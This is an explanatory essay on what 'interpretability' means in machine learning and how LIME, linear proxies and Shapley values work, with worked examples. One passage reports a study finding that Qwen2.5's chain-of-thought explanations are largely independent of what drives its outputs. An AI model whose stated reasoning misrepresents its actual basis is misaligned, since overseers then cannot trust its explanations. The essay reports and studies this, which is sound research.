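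- Compute first and then translate: (0, 0) → 1 → "even".
- Translate first and then reason: (0, 0) → "not a one, not red" → "even", because the digit must be a zero.

Both routes give the same answer. If they do for every possible input, mathematicians say the diagram of the routes commutes, and Barbiero and colleagues count the function as completely interpretable to that user. If the routes agree on only some inputs, the function is partially interpretable. The translation also has to be sensible. A user who translated both 0 and 1 as "it is a one" would call the zero odd by the second route, so the diagram would not commute.

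Checking every input is usually impossible. A picture of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues mistakenly put this above the number of atoms in the observable universe (usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰), but it is still too many to check. They therefore propose checking agreement on a few human concepts, such as "red" and "one", instead of on pixels. This works only if the concepts preserve all the information that matters for the task.

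The definition compares only results, not the methods used to reach them. Someone who tests whether a number is even by halving it always gets the same answer as a program that checks the last digit, so the program is interpretable to that person. The six-weight proxy does well for the same reason. A loan officer who calculates the weighted sum by hand reaches the model's decision on 98% of applications, so the model is partially interpretable to that officer. The bank's story fails because applicants who reason from it do not reach the model's decisions. The printout meets the definition only for a user with unlimited time. Barbiero and colleagues accept this kind of consequence, since they say any function is interpretable in principle.

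### The Standard Interpretable Model

A year later, a partly overlapping team proposed a more demanding theory. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, define interpretability relative to a "target entity", which may be an expert, a group of people or even another AI system. They work out the theory for a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. A model is interpretable to this user under the following conditions:

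- **Shared concepts.** The model and the user must mean the same thing by each concept. If someone enlarges the apple in a picture, the model's score for "size" must go up.
- **Dependence on those concepts.** Once the concepts are fixed, nothing else may change the output. If the model's reason for the answer "apple" is that the object is small and round, changing the background must make no difference.
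- **Manageable combinations.** The model must combine concepts in ways the user can follow, which rules out a rule with a thousand conditions.

Each condition can be written as a symmetry, a statement about what must stay the same when something else changes, so a model can be tested for violations. The team tested chain-of-thought explanations, the intermediate steps that a language model writes out on the way to an answer. They measured whether the model's prediction was sensitive to the same changes as its written explanation, on a scale from 0 (the dependence condition holds) to 1 (the worst possible violation). Scores for the language model Qwen2.5 were above 0.8. The team concluded that the explanations may be plausible but are largely independent of the information the model uses to produce its next piece of text.

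In the team's comparison of methods, LIME and ordinary linear regression both get a cross on all three conditions. A cross means that the method does nothing to secure the condition, though a particular linear model may still meet it. The rent formula arguably meets all three, since "square metre" means the same in the formula as it does to a tenant. Linear methods assume that their inputs are concepts people share, and the assumption fails for pixels. LIME has the further problem that it describes an opaque model without constraining it, so the model's outputs can still depend on anything in the input.

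Barbiero and colleagues also claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design", which would undercut what Gilpin and colleagues consider the field's main challenge. Barbiero and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support this claim. They trained small language models on short stories, using 623 concepts. The model that predicted text from the concepts alone had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) more than ten times that of an opaque model. Their design closed most of the gap by adding a second channel for information that the concepts leave out. With that channel switched off, the model predicted text roughly as badly as the concepts-only model, so most of the improvement came from outside the interpretable part.

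### Mechanistic interpretability

Some researchers reserve the word "interpretability" for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation. Gambhir and colleagues describe this as analysing a model's computations in terms of "basic mathematical processes, algorithms, or circuits", where a circuit is a group of connected units that together perform an identifiable function. A linear proxy reproduces only a model's outputs and could not distinguish the two parity programs, so it is not mechanistic interpretability. Gambhir and colleagues use the word "interpretability" more broadly because they think understanding a model's structure also depends on whether others can query it, read its code and retrain it.

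Räz's classification in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024) lets us state the difference without reserving the word for either side. He defines interpretability as the problem of understanding properties of machine learning models, which is close to Gilpin and colleagues' "science". He sorts explanations by what they explain and what they use to explain it. Let F be the function from inputs to outputs, M the model that computes it, including its parameters, and D′ new inputs. An investigator with only query access uses D′ and F to explain F, and this is how one makes a linear proxy. A salience map uses M to explain a single output. Mechanistic research also uses M, often to explain M itself.

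Loan applicants may not want to understand M, but Räz argues that an explanation of their result that draws on M could give them information they couldn't get from any number of queries. Räz thinks that people who say applicants have no use for a model's internals are confusing the two roles.

Mechanistic methods do only slightly better than LIME under the Standard Interpretable Model. A few partly meet its condition of shared concepts because they use examples people have labelled, but none meets the other two conditions even partly. Studying a network after training doesn't stop its outputs from depending on things people have no name for.

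### Opposite uses of "interpretable" and "explainable"

Authors disagree on how interpretability differs from explainability, and can describe the same case in nearly opposite terms. For Gilpin et al., a linear proxy can be interpretable because it is readable, yet fall short of explainability because it is incomplete. In Rudin's usage, the same proxy is an attempt to explain a model that remains uninterpretable.

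Erasmus and colleagues also reverse the order of difficulty, making interpretability more demanding than explainability. According to Beisbart and Räz, they hold that the outputs of neural networks are already explainable, since one can regard a network as a chain of causes leading to its output. Such an explanation can be too complex to understand, and interpretation makes it more understandable by relating it to a second explanation. For Erasmus and colleagues, the printout would presumably be an explanation that still lacks an interpretation, whereas Gilpin and colleagues would deny that it makes the network explainable, because nobody can read it.

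Beisbart and Räz find the distinction by Erasmus and colleagues rather stipulative. Computer scientists who want to improve interpretability usually start with a model they don't understand and have no explanation to interpret. Beisbart and Räz would treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms and define both in terms of understanding. Corrêa de Araújo and colleagues separate the terms differently, using interpretability for what a model does and explainability for why and how it does it. Gambhir and colleagues, like Gilpin and colleagues, hold that a model must be interpretable before it can be explainable, but for them an interpretable model becomes explainable through a link to physics rather than a more complete description.

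### Doing without a definition

Some critics think the search for a definition is a distraction. Krishnan, a philosopher whose 2020 argument Beisbart and Räz discuss, claims that one can state the purposes of interpretability without mentioning interpretability. For example, people want to justify a model's use or find out whether it discriminates against a group. If Krishnan is right, researchers should pursue those purposes directly. Krishnan worries that if researchers call the problem a lack of interpretability, they will mistake one possible solution for the problem itself and overlook other solutions.

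Stephen Casper makes a similar argument in *EIS II*, a post in his series on interpretability for engineers. He illustrates it with a parable based on a real failure in 2015, when a Google image classifier labelled black people as gorillas. In the parable, a researcher called Alice studies the network's internals extensively and forms a detailed hypothesis about the fault. When a colleague edits the network based on her hypothesis, it begins to label many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contain very few black people. He suggests retraining the model on more representative data, which mostly solves the problem.

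In a draft, Casper proposed a definition covering any method that helps people predict or describe something new about a system. He then stopped caring about any particular definition, reasoning that an engineer doesn't need one. He values a test score, a known bias in the data or a circuit if it helps someone learn or do what they want, and the same standard would apply to a linear proxy.

The parable is invented, so it can show only that the simple method sometimes works better. Casper's attitude also suits people who can test whether a repair works. The refused loan applicant can't retrain the bank's model, and an account of the decision may be what they are asking for. Beisbart and Räz consider Krishnan's conclusion too quick for a related reason. Interpretability could be useful, like money, as a means to many ends, and it might also be valuable in itself. Krishnan and Casper are right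 that "it makes the model interpretable" is a poor reason to adopt a method until someone says what the interpretation is for.

### Which definitions admit a linear proxy

The table shows whether fitting a good linear proxy to an opaque model counts as interpretability under each definition.

| Definition | What interpretability belongs to | Does a linear proxy count? |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting in understandable terms | A system, as an ability | Yes, if people can use it |
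| Transparency | A model, its parts or its training | No, it is a post hoc explanation |
| Readable by design | The model that makes the decision | No |
| Extracting relevant knowledge | A use of models | Yes, if it describes the model accurately |
| Understanding or approximating inner workings (physics) | A model and the people with access to it | Yes, as an approximation |
| Inference equivariance | A function, a user and a translation | Partially, as far as the results agree |
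| Standard Interpretable Model | A model, relative to a user | No |
| Mechanistic interpretability | A model's internal computation | No |

Definitions that allow a proxy are based on what a person can learn or predict with its help. The others set requirements for the opaque model itself, which fitting a proxy doesn't change. If a regulator required banks to use interpretable lending models, a bank could keep its forest of 500 trees under Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, as long as it gave each applicant a LIME explanation they could understand and use. Rudin's definition would require the bank to replace the forest with a model that people can read.

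## How a linear proxy is built

LIME is the usual way to build a linear proxy for a single output. It makes several thousand altered copies of the input, runs the opaque model on each, and fits a short weighted sum to the outputs, counting the copies most similar to the original more heavily. At every step, the user makes a choice or accepts the software's default, and these choices affect the explanation.

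### Features that are present or absent

LIME first describes the input with features that a reader can understand, because the model's own features may mean nothing to them. Ribeiro and colleagues call this description the interpretable representation. For a text, it is a list with an entry for each distinct word, set to 1 if the word is present and 0 if LIME has removed it. For an image, each entry stands for a patch of similar neighbouring pixels and is 0 if LIME has greyed out the patch. The list for the original input contains only ones.

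Only the proxy works with the ones and zeros. The opaque model still receives a text or an image. A classifier that uses word embeddings, for example, converts the shortened text into embeddings as it would any other text. LIME therefore keeps both the list of ones and zeros (z′) and the altered text or image (z) for each copy.

According to its documentation, the LIME software treats each distinct word as a single feature by default, so removing "good" from a review deletes every "good" in it. If the classifier uses word order, the user can make each position a separate feature instead, so that a word can matter the first time it appears but not the second.

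### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input x as

ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), over all g in G

The symbols have the following meanings:

- f is the opaque model. For a classifier, f(x) is the probability it gives to one class.
- G is a family of readable models, such as all weighted sums of the words in x, and g is one member of it.
- πₓ(z) is the weight of the copy z, which is larger the closer z is to x.
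- L(f, g, πₓ) measures how badly g matches f on the copies, taking their weights into account.
- Ω(g) measures how complex g is.
- "argmin" means the g that makes the whole expression as small as possible, and ξ(x) is that g.

If there are several classes, LIME fits a separate proxy for each. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain how Google's Inception network classified a picture containing an acoustic guitar. The network gave probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The patches that counted towards "electric guitar" showed the fretboard, which helps explain why the network mistook the acoustic guitar for an electric one.

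The general formula allows decision trees and other readable models, but Ribeiro and colleagues use linear proxies throughout their paper. For these, L is the weighted squared loss:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

For each copy, one squares the difference between the model's output and the proxy's output, then multiplies the result by the copy's weight. One then adds up these products for all the copies.

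Ω(g) is zero if the proxy uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more. K is therefore a fixed limit on complexity, which the user sets in advance. LIME rules out a proxy with K + 1 features even if the extra feature would halve the error.

### Altered copies

LIME makes copies of a text by deleting words at random. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes the default procedure. For each copy, the program picks a number from 1 to the number of distinct words, with every number equally likely, and deletes that many words at random. For a review with 20 distinct words, a copy is as likely to lose one word as 19, and the average copy loses slightly more than half of its words. The software also includes the original text as the first copy.

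The program then runs the opaque model on every copy and records the outputs. The time this takes depends on how fast the model runs and how many copies there are. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain an output of a random forest with 1,000 trees, which took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one output of the Inception network took about ten minutes.

A review with 20 distinct words has about a million possible copies, and LIME samples 5,000 of them by default, so two runs use different copies and give slightly different weights. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the weights converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows. Their proof requires a number of copies that rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, which would be impractical. But in their experiments with texts of around 30 distinct words, 5,000 copies were enough to bring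 the weights close to the predicted values.

### Weighting the copies

The weight of a copy comes from an exponential kernel:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D(x, z) is the distance between the original and the copy, and σ is the kernel width. The original has a distance of 0 and a weight of 1. At a distance of σ the weight is about 0.37, and at 2σ it is about 0.02. A small σ makes the fit depend almost entirely on copies very similar to the original, and a very large σ makes all copies count about equally. The documentation of eli5, another software package that implements LIME, warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations.

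For texts, the software measures the cosine distance between the two lists of ones and zeros, which depends on the angle between them. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that this distance depends only on the share of words removed. A copy that has lost "not" gets the same weight as a copy that has lost "the", although the first deletion may reverse the meaning of the review. At the default width, a copy missing half of its words has a weight of 0.50, a copy missing three quarters has 0.14, and an empty text has 0.0003. (The software divides by 2σ² where the formula of 2016 has σ², so a given width does not mean quite the same thing in the two.)

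### Choosing K features and fitting the weights

Finding the best K words exactly would mean trying every combination. With 50 words and K = 6, there are almost 16 million. Ribeiro and colleagues use an approximation based on the Lasso, a form of regression that adds a penalty to the loss:

Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + λ Σ |wⱼ|

Here wⱼ is the weight of the j-th word, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Each unit of weight adds λ to the penalty, so a word's weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero reduces the loss by more than λ per unit. When λ is very large, every weight is zero. As the program lowers λ, words enter the sum, usually the most useful ones first, and the program stops when K of them have nonzero weights.

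The penalty also makes the weights of the chosen words smaller than they should be. The program therefore discards these weights and fits the K words again by least squares, without the penalty. Mardaoui and Garreau give the solution of a weighted least-squares fit in matrix form:

β = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀWy

Each row of Z is a 1 followed by the ones and zeros of one copy, W has the copies' weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and y lists the model's outputs. The result β contains the intercept, which is the proxy's output when every word is absent, followed by one weight for each word.

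The proxy's weights can be informative even without an exact interpretation. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. For one post, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class.

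By default, the software does not use the Lasso. If the user asks for six features or fewer, it starts with none and adds them one at a time. For larger numbers, including the default of ten, it fits a weight for every feature and keeps those with the largest weights. It also replaces least squares with ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights. Mardaoui and Garreau show that this penalty hardly matters for a text with a few dozen words and 5,000 copies, because the squared errors add up to far more than the penalty.

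The table lists the other defaults in the documentation.

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Distinct words | Patches | Columns |
| Copies | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | Cosine | Cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 25 (the program multiplies the distance by 100) | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Features in the proxy | 10 | In effect, all patches | 10 |

### Tables of numbers

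How to remove a number from a table is less obvious. Every patient has an age, and setting it to zero would describe a newborn. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the software's solution in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The program divides each numeric column into four ranges, each containing a quarter of the training data. To make a copy, it picks one range at random for each column and draws a value from within it. The interpretable feature is 1 if the copy's value lies in the same range as the original's and 0 otherwise. If a column contains categories, such as types of chest pain, the program draws each category as often as it occurs in the training data and records whether it matches the original's.

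An explanation then assigns a weight to a statement such as "age between 48 and 56" instead of to age itself. This is easy to read but limits what people can do with the proxy. Suppose a loan applicant earns $3,000 a month, which is in the $2,500 to $3,600 range, and wants to know whether earning $1,000 more would have helped. A rise to $4,000 changes the feature from 1 to 0, but so does a fall to $2,000, so the proxy predicts the same result for both. The applicant would need a proxy fitted to the actual incomes. The software can do this if the user switches off the ranges, but it then samples incomes around the average applicant unless the user sets it to sample around this one.

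The copies are also not very local. In a table with 13 columns of numbers, a copy shares the original's range in about three columns on average. The chance that it shares all 13 is one in 67 million, so it is very unlikely that any of the 5,000 random copies does. The kernel does little to correct this. With the default width in the documentation, a copy that differs from the original in every column still gets 41% of the original's weight, however many columns there are. (Garreau and von Luxburg give the width as √(0.75d) for d columns, which would make it 51%.)

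Garreau and von Luxburg also note that the program draws each column independently, so its samples don't preserve correlations in the data. LIME may therefore query the model about patients who could not exist, as TREPAN did when it generated examples for its trees.

### A worked example

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a review is positive, and its output depends only on whether the review contains the words "not" and "good". It gives 0.5 if the review contains neither word, 0.9 for "good" alone, 0.4 for "not" alone and 0.1 for both. The input to explain is "not good".

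This text has only four variants, so one can use each once instead of sampling. In the default procedure, about half of the 5,000 copies of a two-word text would be empty, and only one would be the original. Let D² be the number of words removed and σ = 1. The weights are then 1 for the original, e⁻¹ = 0.368 for each text with one word removed, and e⁻² = 0.135 for the empty text. With only two words, no selection is necessary.

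The proxy is g = b + n·(not) + a·(good), where (not) and (good) are 1 or 0. The loss is

(0.1 − b − n − a)² + 0.368 (0.9 − b − a)² + 0.368 (0.4 − b − n)² + 0.135 (0.5 − b)²

At the minimum, small changes to b, n or a no longer reduce the loss. Setting the three derivatives to zero gives three equations:

1.871 b + 1.368 n + 1.368 a = 0.646

1.368 b + 1.368 n + 1.000 a = 0.247

1.368 b + 1.000 n + 1.368 a = 0.431

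The numbers on the left are sums of weights. For example, 1.871 is the total for all four variants, and 1.368 is the total for the two that contain "not". The numbers on the right are the same kind of sum, with each weight multiplied by the model's output.

Subtracting the second equation from the third leaves 0.368 (a − n) = 0.184, so a is n + 0.5. Putting this into the first two equations leaves two equations with two unknowns:

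1.871 b + 2.736 n = −0.038

1.368 b + 2.368 n = −0.253

Solving them without intermediate rounding gives an intercept of b = 0.87 and a weight of n = −0.61 for "not", and therefore a weight of a = −0.11 for "good". These three values are the explanation of "not good".

| Variant | Weight in the fit | Model | Proxy | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.003 |
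| "good" | 0.368 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.007 |
| "not" | 0.368 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.007 |
| neither word | 0.135 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.019 |

The weighted errors add up to 0.035. They would add up to 0.178 for a proxy that always gave the weighted average of the model's outputs, 0.345, so the weighted R² is 1 − 0.035/0.178, or about 0.80.

The proxy is close to the model on the text it explains, where it outputs 0.15 and the model outputs 0.10. It is furthest from the model on the empty text, where errors count least. "Good" has a negative weight in the proxy because adding it after "not" lowers the model's output from 0.4 to 0.1. "Good" alone raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9, but the kernel gives more weight to the pair of texts that contain "not".

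### Submodular pick

A user learns little about the whole model from a single explanation and doesn't have time to read thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore propose a method called submodular pick, which shows the user a small number B of explanations, chosen to cover as many important features as possible without repetition.

The program first explains a large set of inputs and puts the results in a table, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the size of feature j's weight in the explanation of input i, ignoring its sign. The importance of a feature in the whole set is

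Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

Because of the square root, a word with the same weight in 100 explanations counts ten times as much as a word in one explanation, not 100 times. The coverage of a selection V is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of its explanations:

c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ, over every feature j with Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V

In an invented example, the explanation of review A contains the words "good", "plot" and "acting", that of review B contains "good" and "plot", and that of review C contains "price" and "delivery". All weights are 1, and the user will read two explanations. "Good" and "plot" each appear in two explanations, so each has an importance of √2 ≈ 1.41, and the other words have an importance of 1. The coverage is 3.83 for A, 2.83 for B and 2 for C, so the program takes A first. B would then add nothing, because A already contains both of its words, while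 C would add 2. The program takes C second, although B has more coverage on its own.

Choosing the explanation that adds the most coverage at each step does not always produce the best selection. Finding the best selection is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But coverage is submodular, meaning that an explanation never adds more to a larger selection than it would have added to a smaller one contained in it. For functions of this kind, the step-by-step method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

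By default, the software explains 1,000 randomly chosen inputs and shows five of the explanations. With 5,000 copies of each input, this takes five million queries, which may be expensive if a company charges for each query to its model. The method also needs features that mean the same thing in every input, as words do. The third patch of one photograph is unrelated to the third patch of another, and Ribeiro and colleagues left images for later research.

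Ignoring the signs of the weights has a disadvantage that they don't discuss. If "good" counts strongly towards a positive rating in one review and against it in another, the program treats the word as covered once it has picked either explanation. The user may then see only the first explanation and conclude that the model always treats "good" as praise.

### One linear proxy for the whole model

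One can also fit a single weighted sum to the model over all the data, which is simpler than collecting local explanations. One runs the model on a large set of ordinary inputs and fits the weights by least squares. Every input counts equally, so there is no kernel, and altered copies are unnecessary if enough real inputs are available. Anyone can then apply the resulting formula to a new input without querying the model again.

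Fitting a single proxy to all the reviews can give a very different result for the same invented model. Suppose that of 1,000 reviews, 480 contain "good" without "not", 400 contain neither word, 100 contain "not" without "good", and 20 contain both. The best single proxy has an intercept of 0.53, a weight of +0.35 for "good" and a weight of −0.24 for "not". Its R² over the 1,000 reviews is 0.85, slightly higher than the local proxy's 0.80. But for "not good" it gives 0.64, which would make the review positive, while the model gives 0.10. The 20 reviews with both words are too few to affect the fit much.

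The local proxy, by contrast, does well on "not good" but gives 0.87 for a review with neither word, where the model gives 0.50 and the global proxy 0.53. A developer who wants to know how the model treats most reviews should prefer the global proxy, and someone who wants to know why the model rejected "not good" should prefer the local one.

### Reasons that the proxy cannot express

Ribeiro and colleagues mention two limits of their method. One is that the interpretable representation may be unable to express the model's reason. For example, a model might classify sepia-toned photographs as "retro". LIME can grey out some of the patches, but the rest stay sepia, so the model may well still classify the photograph as "retro". The classification depends on the overall colour, which weights on individual patches cannot represent. A user who suspected this could add a feature for colour and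 have LIME switch the photograph between sepia and ordinary colours, but would have to think of the reason first.

The default representation of texts has similar gaps. LIME deletes words but never adds any, so an explanation can contain only words in the text. If a model rejects a job application because the word "degree" is missing, the explanation can't include that reason. LIME also never changes word order, so it can't show that a model treats "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" differently.

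The other limit is that the model may be strongly non-linear even close to the input, so a faithful linear proxy may not exist, however many copies LIME uses. "Not good" is a mild case. The effect of each word depends on the other, so no choice of three numbers can match all four of the model's outputs, and more copies would only repeat the same four variants. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the proxy matches the model on the copies, which the software does with R², and showing the result to the user. They also suggest using this measurement to choose between linear proxies and other readable models, but did not try it.

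Later researchers have modified nearly every step. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists 14 variants, including its own. Nine of them still fit some form of linear model, which casts doubt on the paper's claim that the field has concentrated on choosing a better kind of proxy. Most of those nine change how the program makes or weights the copies. One replaces random sampling with clusters of similar data, so that every run gives the same result, and another searches for a good kernel width. Such changes can make an explanation more stable, but a weighted sum still has no way to express that "good" means something different after "not".

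## What the weights of a linear proxy mean

In the proxy for "not good", the word "good" had a weight of −0.11. With a somewhat wider kernel, the same procedure gives "good" a positive weight, although the model has not changed. Interpreting a weight therefore requires knowing which copies the proxy had to match, how much each copy counted, and what the program substituted for removed features.

### The kernel width and the weight of "good"

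In the invented model, adding "good" changes the output by −0.3 if the text contains "not" and by +0.4 if it does not. A linear proxy has only one weight for "good", so it has to average the two effects. Let a = exp(−1/σ²), which is the weight of a text that has lost one word. The least-squares solution is then

weight of "good" = (−0.3 + 0.4a) / (1 + a) = −0.3 + 0.7a / (1 + a)

The effect without "not" counts only a times as much as the effect after "not", because the texts that reveal it are one word further from the original. Adding "not" lowers the output by 0.8 if "good" is present and by 0.1 if it is absent, and the same averaging gives

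weight of "not" = −0.8 + 0.7a / (1 + a)

| Kernel width σ | a | Weight of "good" | Weight of "not" | Weighted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.80 | Close to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | −0.29 | −0.79 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.37 | −0.11 | −0.61 | 0.80 |
| 1.86 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.68 |
| Very large | 1 | +0.05 | −0.45 | 0.63 |

The weight of "good" changes sign at a = 0.75, where σ is about 1.86. The values at both ends of the table have useful meanings. One is −0.30, so deleting "good" from this particular text would raise the output by 0.30. The other is +0.05, the average change from adding "good" across all four variants, counted equally. The weight at σ = 1 is between these two effects and probably doesn't measure anything a user would want to know.

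The sign of a word's weight can also change with the kernel width on real texts. In one experiment by Mardaoui and Garreau, the word "came" had a negative weight at a kernel width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default is 0.25 on this scale. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width.

R² rises towards 1 as the kernel narrows, but often only because the proxy has less to explain. With a very narrow kernel, only three texts have any real weight (the original and the two with one word missing), and a proxy with three numbers can match any three outputs. For the empty text, the narrowest proxy gives a probability of 1.20, which is impossible. Smooth functions behave similarly, because almost any curve is nearly straight over a short enough range. A line fitted to x² between 0.9 and 1.1 has an R² of 0.999. (Around x = 0, where the curve is level, R² stays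 at 0 however narrow the range.) In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) found a small effect of this kind in their own variant of LIME, whose average R² rose from 0.890 to 0.908 when they shrank the neighbourhood to a fifth of its radius.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single local explanation provides no tangible information about a complex model unless we can assume that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. This seems right for a bare list of weights, since a reader who doesn't know how far from the original input the weights hold can't apply them to any other input. A list that comes with its kernel width and R² is more useful, because the perturbed copies of the input used to fit the proxy are evidence about nearby inputs.

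### Narrow neighbourhoods and gradients

The gradient of a function at a point is the list of its slopes, one for each feature. If the copies vary continuously around the input, the weights of a linear fit approach the gradient as the neighbourhood shrinks. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) use this connection to show that several gradient methods are also local linear fits. For example, SmoothGrad averages the gradient over randomly disturbed copies of the input, and this average approaches the plain gradient as the disturbances shrink.

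LIME for text has no such limit, because the smallest change it can make is to delete a word. In the narrowest neighborhood, its weights are therefore the effects of single deletions, such as −0.30 for "good". For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that the weights for smooth models resemble integrated gradients summed over each patch. Integrated gradients accumulate the slopes along a straight path from a reference image to the real one.

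For tables, one can compare LIME's weights with known slopes by explaining a model that is already linear. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derive a formula for the weights in this case. With many copies, it amounts to

weight of feature j = slope of feature j × (average value of j inside the input's range − average value outside it)

where the kernel weights both averages. If the model ignores a feature, its slope is zero and so is its weight, which is reassuring. But the difference in brackets depends on the settings and can also be zero. Garreau and von Luxburg tried a model with ten features whose output was 10x₁ − 10x₂. At a kernel width of 1, the weights were about 11.4 and −4.1, although both features matter equally to the model. At a width of 0.53, the weight of x₂ vanished.

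LIME can give a feature no weight because the effects of values above and below the original's range cancel out. Suppose a loan model's score rises steadily with income, and an applicant's income is in the middle. Copies with higher incomes score higher and copies with lower incomes score lower, so the average score outside the range may equal the average inside. LIME then gives income no weight for this applicant, even though the score rises with income. Garreau and von Luxburg measured distance on the actual values, whereas the software uses the ones and zeros by default, so their numbers don't apply to it exactly. They advise against reading much into the size of LIME's weights. A very narrow kernel doesn't help, because all the copies that influence the fit would then lie in the same ranges as the original, leaving no differences to compare. In their later analysis of the default software,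 Garreau and von Luxburg also find misleading artefacts for models that divide the inputs into blocks, as decision trees do.

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that, if LIME keeps all the words and uses enough altered copies of the text, its weights for a sum of models are the sums of its weights for the separate models. A word can therefore also get a weight of zero if it raises the output of half the trees in a forest and lowers that of the other half by the same amount, even though every tree uses it.

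### Shapley values

A popular alternative to LIME's kernel comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a group's winnings among its members according to how much each adds when they join one at a time. That amount depends on the order in which they join, so he averaged it over all orders.

We can add the words of "not good" to an empty text in two orders. The model's output for the empty text is 0.5. If "not" comes first, it lowers the output by 0.1, and "good" then lowers it by another 0.3. If "good" comes first, it raises the output by 0.4, and "not" then lowers it by 0.8. Averaged over the two orders, "not" changes the output by −0.45 and "good" changes it by +0.05. Adding these averages to 0.5 gives 0.1, the model's output for the whole text.

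For M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features other than i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected Shapley values with linear proxies. They call their approach SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They prove that, once one has decided what it means to remove a feature, only one set of weights has the following properties:

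- **Local accuracy.** The proxy's output for the input it explains equals the model's output.
- **Missingness.** A feature that is absent from the input gets no weight.
- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its weight does not fall.

These weights are the Shapley values. LIME's proxy for "not good" has an output of 0.15 instead of 0.10, so it lacks local accuracy.

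Lundberg and Lee also show that a weighted linear fit produces Shapley values if each variant with s of the M features present has the weight

π = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. The weight is infinite for the original and for the variant with nothing left, which means that the proxy must match the model exactly on both. For "not good", the intercept must therefore be 0.5 and the two weights must add up to −0.4. The two remaining texts count equally, so the fit minimises

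(0.4 − weight of "good")² + (−0.1 − weight of "not")²

The solution is again +0.05 and −0.45. The proxy with a very wide kernel has the same two weights, but its output for "not good" is 0.28. With three or more words, its weights would usually differ from the Shapley values too.

The Shapley kernel isn't local in the way LIME's is. For a 20-word review, it gives a text with only one word left the same weight as a text with only one word missing. That weight is almost 50,000 times the weight of any single text with ten words left. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that choosing this kernel significantly changes how a fit divides non-linear effects among the features.

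The number of variants doubles with each additional word, so KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that uses this fit, runs the model on a random sample of them. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) solves the same constrained fit and adds an unbiased estimator whose errors are easier to analyse.

The uniqueness proof is a good reason to prefer Shapley values only if a reader wants those properties. Suppose the writer of "not good" wonders whether to delete "good". The Shapley value of +0.05 suggests that the word helps, but deleting it would raise the output from 0.1 to 0.4. LIME's −0.11 at least has the right sign here. Local accuracy is also easy to mistake for evidence of quality. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) scores SHAP's fidelity by whether the values add up to the model's output. KernelSHAP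 imposes that sum as a constraint, so a nearly perfect score is to be expected.

### What an absent feature means

In the rent formula, the size of a 50-square-metre flat can get a weight of 12, 600 or −120, and all three numbers describe the formula correctly. The gradient for size is 12 for every flat. A method that replaces the size with zero gives a weight of 600, because that is what the size adds to the rent. A flat cannot have no size, though, whereas deleting a word is a fairly natural way to make it absent. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is the slope times the difference from the average. If the average flat has 60 square metres, the weight is 12 × (50 − 60) = −120.

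Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that would recover the model if the model were itself linear. For continuous features, this favours the gradient, which gives the slope of 12, over LIME and KernelSHAP in their usual forms, which multiply the slope by the feature's value. This check is sensible for a developer who wants to know the formula, but a tenant who asks how much of the rent is due to the flat's size would rather have the product, 600.

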